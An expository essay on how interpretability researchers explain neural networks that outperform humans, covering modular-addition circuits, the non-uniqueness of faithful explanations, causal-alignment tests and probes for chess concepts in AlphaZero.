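# What counts as explaining a model on tasks with no known human algorithm

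## Superhuman models and the missing reference algorithm

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings (the weights) come from training on data, so nobody writes down the procedure it follows. For some tasks, people already know a good procedure and can look for it inside the network, but when the network does better than any person, there is no known procedure to look for. The best-studied cases of this kind are chess engines, protein-structure predictors and weather models. Researchers have had to rely on other standards for explaining these models: that a concept is present in the network, that the network uses it, that it accounts for the behaviour, that it is new, that people can learn it, or that it agrees with independent science.

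A chess position from work on AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, illustrates the difficulty. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe a position in which Black's weakened king stands on f8 and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues judge it the only one that keeps White's advantage. Their 2023 preprint of the same study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, adds that a grandmaster with limited time chose the rook capture, which the grandmaster thought only equalised.

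The queen move is good because White cannot break through near the king, and from c1 the queen can go on to c4, where it supports play against Black's weaker side. Anyone with a board can follow this reasoning, but how the program arrived at the move is much less clear. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the program's two parts in detail. The first is a neural network that takes a position as input. Its policy head gives a probability for each move, and its value head gives the expected result of the game. The second part, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses those outputs to explore future moves, and the move it selects may differ from the one the network initially rated highest. People wrote the search, so its steps are known, but the network learned by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone.

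AlphaZero's network matters a great deal to its results. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the system won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, a hand-built champion engine. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Something in the network makes up for this thousandfold difference in search. For the queen move, Schut and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal activity that goes with this plan and others like it. They warn that any label for the direction oversimplifies it, including their own, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". That label describes the moves fairly well, but nobody could use it to write a program that finds them.

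### What a reference algorithm supplies

A much smaller network shows what is missing here. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

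When Nanda and colleagues took the network apart, they found that it treats addition as rotation. Its first stage places each number on a circle, much as a clock face places the hours. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network holds the cosine and sine of that angle. The middle of the network combines the values for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

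cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This yields the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The last stage then scores each candidate answer c as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because a single frequency can barely distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. For 100 + 20, frequency 14 gives the right answer, 7, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 15 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives 15 a score of −0.99. With equal weights, the five scores add up to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for 15.

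Because the algorithm specifies which quantity should appear at each stage, Nanda and colleagues could test the stages separately. They found ten directions in the middle layer, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, and the predicted formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along each one. They replaced 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with formulas of the expected kind, and the network's loss (the standard measure of its error) rose by only 3%. When they computed the final scores from the five cosines alone, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore did better than the network it described, which is strong evidence for the explanation. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

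The researchers did not know the answer beforehand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that people understood this strategy only in retrospect, since a person would add and carry. But the researchers already knew the mathematics, including the identities and Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into its frequencies. They therefore knew where to look and could recognise what they found.

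Networks also learn to multiply and keep the remainder, but for some time their internals looked like a jumble of every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the choice of Fourier transform, which suited addition but not multiplication. With the right transform, the network turns out to use discrete logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. For example, with remainders after division by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, adding the exponents turns 2 × 6 into 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. The network's orderly algorithm was hard to see because people had analyzed it in the wrong terms, and nobody knows what the right terms would be for chess.

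Even the account of modular addition has changed since 2023. Other researchers found networks that average the two points on the circle, whereas the first network adds their angles. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. A reference algorithm therefore gives researchers something definite to argue about, though it does not settle every dispute over which description is best.

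### Three more models

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This network handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a word, so a researcher can inspect the activations (the numbers a network computes at an intermediate layer) for a single square. The network is strong even without search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

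ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a task that people cannot do by inspection. Its first part is ESM-2, a protein language model. According to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, ESM-2 learned from more than 65 million sequences by filling in hidden amino acids. Two further modules turn its output into the positions of atoms. ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold2, which starts by collecting related sequences, but it runs 10 to 100 times faster.

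GraphCast forecasts the weather by predicting the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its recent state, then feeding each prediction back in to forecast further. *GraphCast* (2022) reports ten-day forecasts of hundreds of variables on a quarter-degree grid in under a minute. The usual comparison is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Google DeepMind (2023) found GraphCast more accurate than HRES on over 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable and forecast time.

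### Three things called ground truth

Researchers often complain that interpretability lacks a "ground truth", and they can mean quite different things by it.

One is outcome truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether the model's answer is right. All of these models have it, though it is less certain than the term suggests. A chess game has a result, but the best move in a complicated middlegame is an estimate unless someone can search to the end of the game. Laboratories measure protein structures, but according to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, ESMFold also trained on about 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, another neural network. GraphCast learned from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical forecasting model.

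People also use the term for agreed labels for concepts. Chess has many of these. Stockfish contains hand-written functions that score concepts like king safety and piece mobility, and McGrath and colleagues used such functions along with 116 of their own. But these labels cover only concepts that people have already named, and two engine designers could reasonably score king safety in different ways. Labels for helices and binding sites in proteins, and for cyclones and fronts on weather maps, are also useful but incomplete.

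The last meaning is the algorithm inside the network. In one sense researchers already have this, since they can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, clarify this with three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the steps and the representations, and the implementation level concerns the physical or arithmetical details. Researchers know nearly everything about a neural network's implementation, but they do not know the algorithms that AlphaZero, ESMFold and GraphCast use.

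| Task | Outcome truth | Agreed concept labels | Algorithm inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Complete: every input has a known answer | Yes: angles and frequencies | Known in detail for small networks |
| Chess | Game results, deeper search | Partial: the concepts players have named | Unknown |
| Protein structure | Laboratory measurements | Partial: annotated parts and families | Unknown |
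| Weather | Observations and reanalysis | Partial: named weather systems | Unknown |

The gap in the last column is easy to overlook when the first column is well filled. A chess network's wins are good evidence about the quality of its moves, but very little evidence about any particular account of how it chooses them.

### What "no known human algorithm" means

Taken literally, the phrase is false for chess, proteins and weather alike. People have known procedures for all of them for decades.

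Chess is a finite game, so an exhaustive search could in principle find the result of perfect play from every position. It would mark each finished position as won, lost or drawn, then work backwards, giving every earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. The game is too large for this in practice. If every position offered 30 legal moves, looking five moves ahead for both sides would mean searching about 590 trillion lines of play. At Stockfish's 60 million positions a second, that would take about 114 days, and looking ten moves ahead would take 590 trillion times as long. Real engines skip most of these lines, so their searches are not exhaustive. The first AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), could report only a belief that perfect play leads to a draw.

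The known procedure for proteins is molecular simulation, in which a program computes the forces between the atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second needs around a trillion steps. Simulations have folded some small, fast proteins this way, but most proteins would require too much computation.

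Weather forecasting is different because it has a known procedure that works, and national weather services run it every day. Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the motion and heat of the air. It needs more computation than GraphCast and is somewhat less accurate. According to Google DeepMind, a conventional ten-day forecast takes hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines.

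Nothing so far shows that the networks follow any of these procedures, and there are some reasons to doubt it. Leela's network does the same amount of computation on every position, which rules out exhaustive search, although Jenner and colleagues found signs that it looks a few moves ahead in certain positions. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* that ESM-2 relies on patterns that evolution has left in protein sequences, which is very different from computing forces. GraphCast advances six hours at a time where a numerical model advances by minutes, so it cannot be carrying out the same calculation step by step, though it could have learned something equivalent to parts of it.

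The older Stockfish is an awkward case for any definition, since people wrote it and it already played better than they did. But chess players have no written procedure that judges positions as well as AlphaZero's network does with a similar amount of computation. For interpretability, a task has no known human algorithm when nobody can write down a procedure that matches the network's performance with similar computation and that there is some reason to expect inside the network. By that standard, a researcher studying GraphCast is not much better placed than one studying AlphaZero, even though the equations of the atmosphere are in textbooks. Researchers can still use those equations to test whether a forecast makes physical sense.

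### Explaining the network and explaining the domain

People want two kinds of explanation from these models and do not always distinguish them. One describes the steps by which the network gets from an input to an output. The other is about chess, proteins or the weather, and uses the network as a source of ideas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly distinguish the two and limit their own theory to explanations of networks. Sharkey and colleagues are interested in both. They argue that an AI that outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know, and that researchers might learn it by studying the AI's representations.

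Explaining a task well does not guarantee explaining the model well, or the reverse. The analysis of the queen move to c1 is a decent explanation of the position, and a student could learn from it, but it would read the same if AlphaZero had found the move in a completely different way. The modular addition work explains the network in great detail but teaches nothing new about addition. Sharkey and colleagues also mention image models that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. "The model looks for fingers" is a correct explanation of such a model, but it explains nothing about fish.

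Claims about the domain and claims about the network therefore need different evidence. Outcomes can support a claim about the domain, wherever the idea came from. If a plan keeps winning, it is a good plan. A claim about the network needs evidence from inside the network, and usually an experiment that changes something there and observes the effect. The fact that a chess idea sounds sensible, for example, doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses it.

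### The tools

Researchers look inside all of these networks with much the same set of tools.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. One concept in the study by McGrath and colleagues is the bishop pair, which equals 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and training gave the probe the weights 3, −2 and 0 and a constant of −2. A position with activations 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 then scores 3 × 2.0 − 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.0 − 2 = 3, which a standard formula converts to a 95% probability that the player has the pair. A position with activations 0.4, 1.5 and 1.0 scores −3.8, or about 2%. The three weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a concept vector when they take it to represent the concept. If the probe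 also does well on new positions, the activations contain information about the concept, though the network may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in a small detail, such as a chess position with and without a certain pawn, and copies selected activations from one run into the other. If replacing the activations of a single square makes the network stop choosing the best move, those activations carried information that the choice depended on.

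Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher removes a component, or sets its activations to zero or to their average, and observes how the output changes. Nanda and colleagues did this when they deleted the ten directions. But ablation puts the network in a state that never occurred during training, so some of the damage may have little to do with the information the component carried.

In steering, the researcher pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Schut and colleagues added a small amount of a concept vector to AlphaZero's activations and counted how many more puzzles involving that concept the network then solved. A positive result is evidence that the direction affects the moves, but it does not establish that the network relies on that direction without steering.

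Unlike probing, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to name the concept first. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary, perhaps 30 out of 20,000. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The features are unlabeled, so a person, or now often another AI model, looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name.

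## Faithful explanations, and whether only one can be faithful

A program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n by keeping a running total, or by multiplying n by n + 1 and halving the result. For n = 4, the running total goes 1, 3, 6, 10, while the formula gives 20 and then 10. The two programs agree for every n, so nobody could distinguish them by their answers alone, but changing an intermediate value can show the difference. If someone adds 1 to the value just before the final step, the running total ends at 11 and the formula at 10.5.

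Suppose a network has learned this task, and a researcher explains that it keeps a running total. The explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the network's internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who draw this distinction, define explanatory faithfulness as a close match, at each layer, between the explanation's intermediate values and the network's activations on a given set of inputs. If the network uses the formula instead, the running-total explanation predicts every output correctly but describes the wrong steps.

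Sometimes a model's behaviour contains no evidence about the steps that produced it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that every recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same outputs at any chosen delay. For one pair of small, noisy networks, no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording a single internal unit can do so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

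### The view that a network contains its own explanation

Explanatory faithfulness only makes sense if the network has definite steps for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, starting from the fact that networks generalise. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, which come from regularities in the world. Regularities make data compressible. For example, an hour of a pendulum's positions can be reduced to an equation and a starting point. A network that generalises therefore contains compact structure that produces its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network's computation, described in terms of what it has learned to represent, is already an explanation of its behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation.

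This requires activations to represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. For example, a researcher studying a chess network might patch in activations from a position with an exposed king and find that the network now treats a safe king as exposed.

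On this view, interpretability research extracts an explanation that is already there, so a researcher's account can be wrong about the network even when it sounds plausible and predicts the outputs. But people also have to be able to follow the explanation. Every network has one exact explanation, the complete record of its arithmetic on an input, but it is far too long to help anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has learned to generalise in this way, and in its weak form, most of it. They may need a lot of time, good teaching and memory aids. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no explanation could make understandable to a person.

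Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and say they offer no argument that it is true. They leave some of its terms for others to define and argue only that interpretability needs at least the weak form. The conjecture matters little for modular addition, where people already knew the mathematics, but the case for being able to explain a chess network that plays better than any human depends mostly on it.

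Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation exists and is unique. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They use it twice. First, neural networks predict extremely well, so it would be a miracle if their internal structure did not correspond to structure in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, including when someone intervenes on them, it would be a miracle if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They then state uniqueness in one short sentence of the conclusion, without a separate step to support it.

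That step is hard to supply. A theory's success is a reason to think it is roughly true, but other theories might have succeeded equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They then looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

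### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its components compute. Others first propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate values. When interventions on those neurons have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm's values, the algorithm and the network are causally aligned.

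The usual measure of this is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and one intermediate value of the algorithm. The researcher uses activation patching to copy the matching neurons' activations from the source run into the base run, makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. IIA is the share of all base-source pairs for which the outputs agree:

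IIA = (pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all pairs)

A made-up network that computes "exclusive or" shows how this works. The function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network's first layer has three units: "at least one", "not both" and a copy of A. In the next layer, "only A" switches on when all three are on, and "only B" switches on when "at least one" and "not both" are on and the copy of A is off. The output is 1 if either "only A" or "only B" is on.

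| A | B | At least one | Not both | Copy of A | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One candidate algorithm is the exclusion rule, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 and not both are. To test its "not both" value, the researcher can take the base A = 1, B = 1 and the source A = 0, B = 1. The base alone gives 0. "Not both" is 1 on the source, so after the swap the exclusion rule combines "at least one" = 1 with "not both" = 1 and outputs 1. In the network, forcing the "not both" unit to 1 leaves all three first-layer units on, which switches on "only A" and also gives an output of 1. The outputs agree for the other 15 pairs too, and for all 16 pairs when the researcher swaps "at least one" instead, so the IIA is 1 for both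 values.

Another candidate is the case rule: only A is 1, or only B is 1. Swapping "only B" between the same two inputs gives 1 in both the rule and the network, and all 16 pairs again agree for both of the rule's values. Both algorithms are perfectly aligned with the same network. The reason is easy to see here, since the network applies the exclusion rule and then sorts the result into cases. But a researcher who had tested only the case rule would have a perfect score and no sign that the explanation left anything out.

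IIA can also be fairly high when the match is wrong. Swapping the copy of A never changes the network's output. But if a researcher matches the exclusion rule's "not both" value to that unit, the network's outputs still agree with the rule's for 11 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.69.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or. They then ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations, which gave an average of about 536 complete interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms, the exclusion rule and the case rule, and tested each against every suitable subset of neurons. Both rules had perfect matches, 159 in total.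 The network had more than 45,000 explanations that passed the field's tests, and most of them were incompatible with each other.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits that differ by a single harmless connection count separately, so the 85 circuits are not 85 unrelated mechanisms. There are also many interpretations for fairly mundane reasons. In another network of the same size, one circuit had 24 interpretations. One of its neurons responded most strongly when both inputs were 1, less when both were 0, and least when they differed. This neuron detects equal inputs if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is 0.151, and two 1s if it is 0.397. Some of the other interpretations differ only for combinations of earlier values that never occur.

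In that network, Méloux and colleagues also tried all 56 exclusive-or formulas up to a certain depth, and four aligned perfectly. Two of these are the same formula with the intermediate values negated, and the other two add a redundant step, so the four are hardly rival theories. But the same formula could be matched to more than one set of neurons, because "not both" matched one neuron in the first hidden layer and "at least one" matched either of the other two. The better evidence for rival algorithms is the network that fitted both the exclusion rule and the case rule, which use different intermediate values.

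The study therefore found all four kinds of ambiguity. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms aligned with one network, and one algorithm aligned with several sets of neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

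Training for longer did not remove the problem. Training one network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network that learns more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which learn many tasks. But when they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

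### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but researchers have found similar ambiguity by testing smaller sets of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer, Scar, requires a model to identify Simba first. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Four neurons were enough to make a small Qwen model prefer Simba, while a Llama model needed eight and a Gemma model seven.

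Across all questions and models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was relatively low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was high. Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory because he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. If it holds up, explanations may be most ambiguous for the close decisions that people would most like to understand.

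Researchers agree less about what rival circuits mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that carry out identical functions in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If this is typical, much of the ambiguity comes from redundancy in the network, and the right explanation of a network with two working routes to an answer mentions both. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices of analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, the explanation depends partly on who did the analysis. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar instability in earlier work, where paraphrasing the prompts that defined a behaviour changed the circuit markedly.

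A narrower question can have a single answer. He et al. looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the components that move information between words) that carried the answer to a simple grammatical task. In each of five models that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. GPT-2 small, which has the same design, needed three heads. So a strict enough question can have only one circuit as its answer in a given model, though an equally accurate model may have a different one. Finding the circuit still doesn't show what its heads compute.

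### Settling for prediction and control

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If it correctly predicts what a model will do and shows people how to change it, it is good enough, even if a second explanation also works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this position, and describes explanations as useful models rather than discoveries of the one true algorithm. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a related case for scientific uses of machine learning. Scientists regularly learn from simplified models they know are partly false. Oh argues that approximate explanations of a network can likewise teach people about the world, as long as researchers treat them as approximations and test the hypotheses they suggest.

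This reply works well for learning about the domain, where people can test an idea by its results, but less well for learning about the network. Two explanations that fit equally well on every tested position can diverge on the next one. With a reference algorithm, a researcher can work out where they would diverge and test that case. For a superhuman chess network, people may not know which positions to try, so someone who wants to rely on a model in unfamiliar situations still has a reason to care about its actual steps.

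### Stricter tests

In the identifiability study, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for causal alignment. IIA checks only the neurons that a researcher has matched to the algorithm. Causal abstraction, the theory that inspired it, also requires an account of the rest of the network, including a causal reason for leaving any component out. In the made-up network for exclusive or, the exclusion rule ignores the second layer and the case rule ignores the first, so neither would meet these requirements alone. A description that included both would meet them, and it would be a better explanation.

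The stricter test compares an explanation only with the network, so it needs no external ground truth. But researchers must first have an explanation to test, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms. For exclusive or, they could list every formula up to a given depth. No such list exists for a chess network, so researchers can test only fragments of an explanation. Requiring an explanation to account for everything also pushes it towards a complete record of the network's arithmetic, which is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader.

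### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they choose between them partly by qualities such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing the same in interpretability. They start from a dispute in which two research groups analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and published incompatible mechanisms. Their framework collects "explanatory virtues", qualities they regard as signs of truth, and defines most of them mathematically.

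Simplicity has several definitions: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Unification is the extent to which an explanation ties separate observations together. For example, if an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always occur together, the probability of seeing both is 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were independent. The gain from connecting them is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is 1 bit. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers its score, where the score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. This penalises explanations that people can easily adjust to fit any data.

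Simplicity is the obvious way to break ties between explanations, but which one is simplest depends on the vocabulary. If the available gates are "and", "or", "not" and "not both", the exclusion rule needs three gates and the case rule needs five. With an added gate for "this but not that", both rules need three. The problem is more serious for the networks that learned modular multiplication, since a search for the simplest explanation in the old terms would have missed their algorithm. With chess networks, a strong preference for what sounds simple to people would count against the concepts that people don't yet have. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks.

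Unification is more promising here, because it needs neither a reference algorithm nor a final choice of vocabulary. An account of AlphaZero's queen move that also predicts the network's choices in hundreds of other positions could be shown wrong in many more ways than one made up for that move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods neglect this virtue, since researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. But a network might work through a collection of special cases, and a unified explanation of such a network would be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge elsewhere that some networks may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Researchers can use the virtues to help choose between explanations, but they still need to check their choice against the network.

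### Random networks and agreement between methods

Other proposals from 2025 aim to catch bad explanations rather than identify the best one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues got a similar result from a language model with random weights. The model had learned nothing, but a simple probe could still use its activations to predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive.

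The remedy is to run the same method on a network with random weights and accept only findings that clearly exceed that baseline. This needs no reference algorithm, and a chess network with random weights is easy to make. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call it a very low bar, however. They would also like researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which means fixing three things in advance: the questions it should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation to consider, and a measure of error. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error over the questions q:

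L(e) = average over q of D(the network's true answer to q, the answer that e gives)

The task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves the minimum, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore. For the made-up network, the exclusion rule and the case rule tie if the questions concern only outputs. They no longer tie if the questions include swaps of the "not both" unit, because only the exclusion rule gives an answer for those. Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends partly on which questions people ask. Where several explanations still tie, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues want researchers to report that uncertainty instead of publishing one explanation as the answer.

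This method is sensible, but it only finds the best explanation among those under consideration. Researchers had good reason to think the candidates for modular addition included the right one, but for chess, where there is no known human algorithm to include, the best candidate may still be a bad explanation.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose agreement as a partial substitute for the missing ground truth. A single method should give similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different ones. Several methods with the same aim should then agree with each other, and their agreement should disappear when the models differ. The second half of each requirement matters because some methods give similar explanations even for very different models. Schuster and Boge cite work finding that many saliency maps, which highlight the parts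 of an image that supposedly matter to a model, looked strikingly similar for trained and untrained networks.

Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and offer definitions rather than new experiments. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence of correctness when the methods share an assumption. Probes, concept vectors and most sparse autoencoders all look for concepts as directions in activation space, so if a chess network stores a concept in another form, they could all miss it. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two methods could both be right but disagree if each finds a different redundant route through the network.

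Comparing models may avoid part of this difficulty. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either of them. The method has so far been applied to toy models and pre-trained language models. It could in principle show that two chess networks work the same way without revealing how they work.

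Claims about part of a network are easier to test than a complete algorithm. For claims that some small set of components carries a particular value, He and colleagues derive how many interventions a researcher needs at a fixed risk of error. The number needed rises steeply when the best set only just passes the threshold, but in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters they certified 220 of 223 such claims about circuits. The guarantee covers only the stated claim, so a person must first name the value to look for. Chess players have been naming useful values for centuries, such as material, mobility and king safety.

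## Finding human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can read many of these values from AlphaZero's network, although it was given only the rules of chess and never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues chose to study it partly for that reason. Others had already found human concepts in networks that recognise images or process language, but those networks learned from data produced by people, and sometimes from categories people had chosen. McGrath and colleagues thought that if AlphaZero's network had contained nothing resembling human concepts, further attempts to understand it would probably not have been productive.

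"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" counts a concept as present in a layer if a simple probe can predict it from that layer's activations, whether or not the network uses it.

### From a concept to a score

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The bishop-pair concept returns 1 or 0. Others return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a continuous score, such as Stockfish's rating of king safety. The concepts they wrote themselves include forks, pins and whether the opponent is threatening mate in one.

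The researchers took 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 of the remaining positions and tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts like the bishop pair, they made sure that half the positions had the concept.

The next step is to run each position through the network and record the activations at the end of one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers (each a block of smaller operations), and McGrath and colleagues recorded 16,384 activations from each, or 256 for every square of the board. The bishop-pair probe has one weight for each activation, plus a constant. Training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

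loss = average of (σ(w·z + b) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

where z is the list of activations, c is the value of the concept, and σ is the function that converts the weighted total to a probability. For continuous concepts, the probe leaves out σ. The λ term penalises large weights.

In the earlier example with three activations, the weights 3, −2 and 0 and the constant −2 gave a probability of 95% for a position with the pair and 2% for one without it. The average squared error is only 0.001, but with λ = 0.01 the penalty adds 0.07, for a total loss of 0.071. Halving the weights and the constant gives less confident probabilities of 82% and 13%. This raises the error to 0.025 but lowers the penalty to 0.035, so the total loss falls to 0.060. Over thousands of activations, the penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer.

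The probe is kept simple because a powerful one could itself learn to compute the concept from the locations of the pieces. Its success would then be little evidence that AlphaZero represents the concept.

For yes-or-no concepts, the final score is twice the share of correct answers on the test positions, minus 1. Guessing therefore scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For continuous concepts it is r², the coefficient of determination:

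r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

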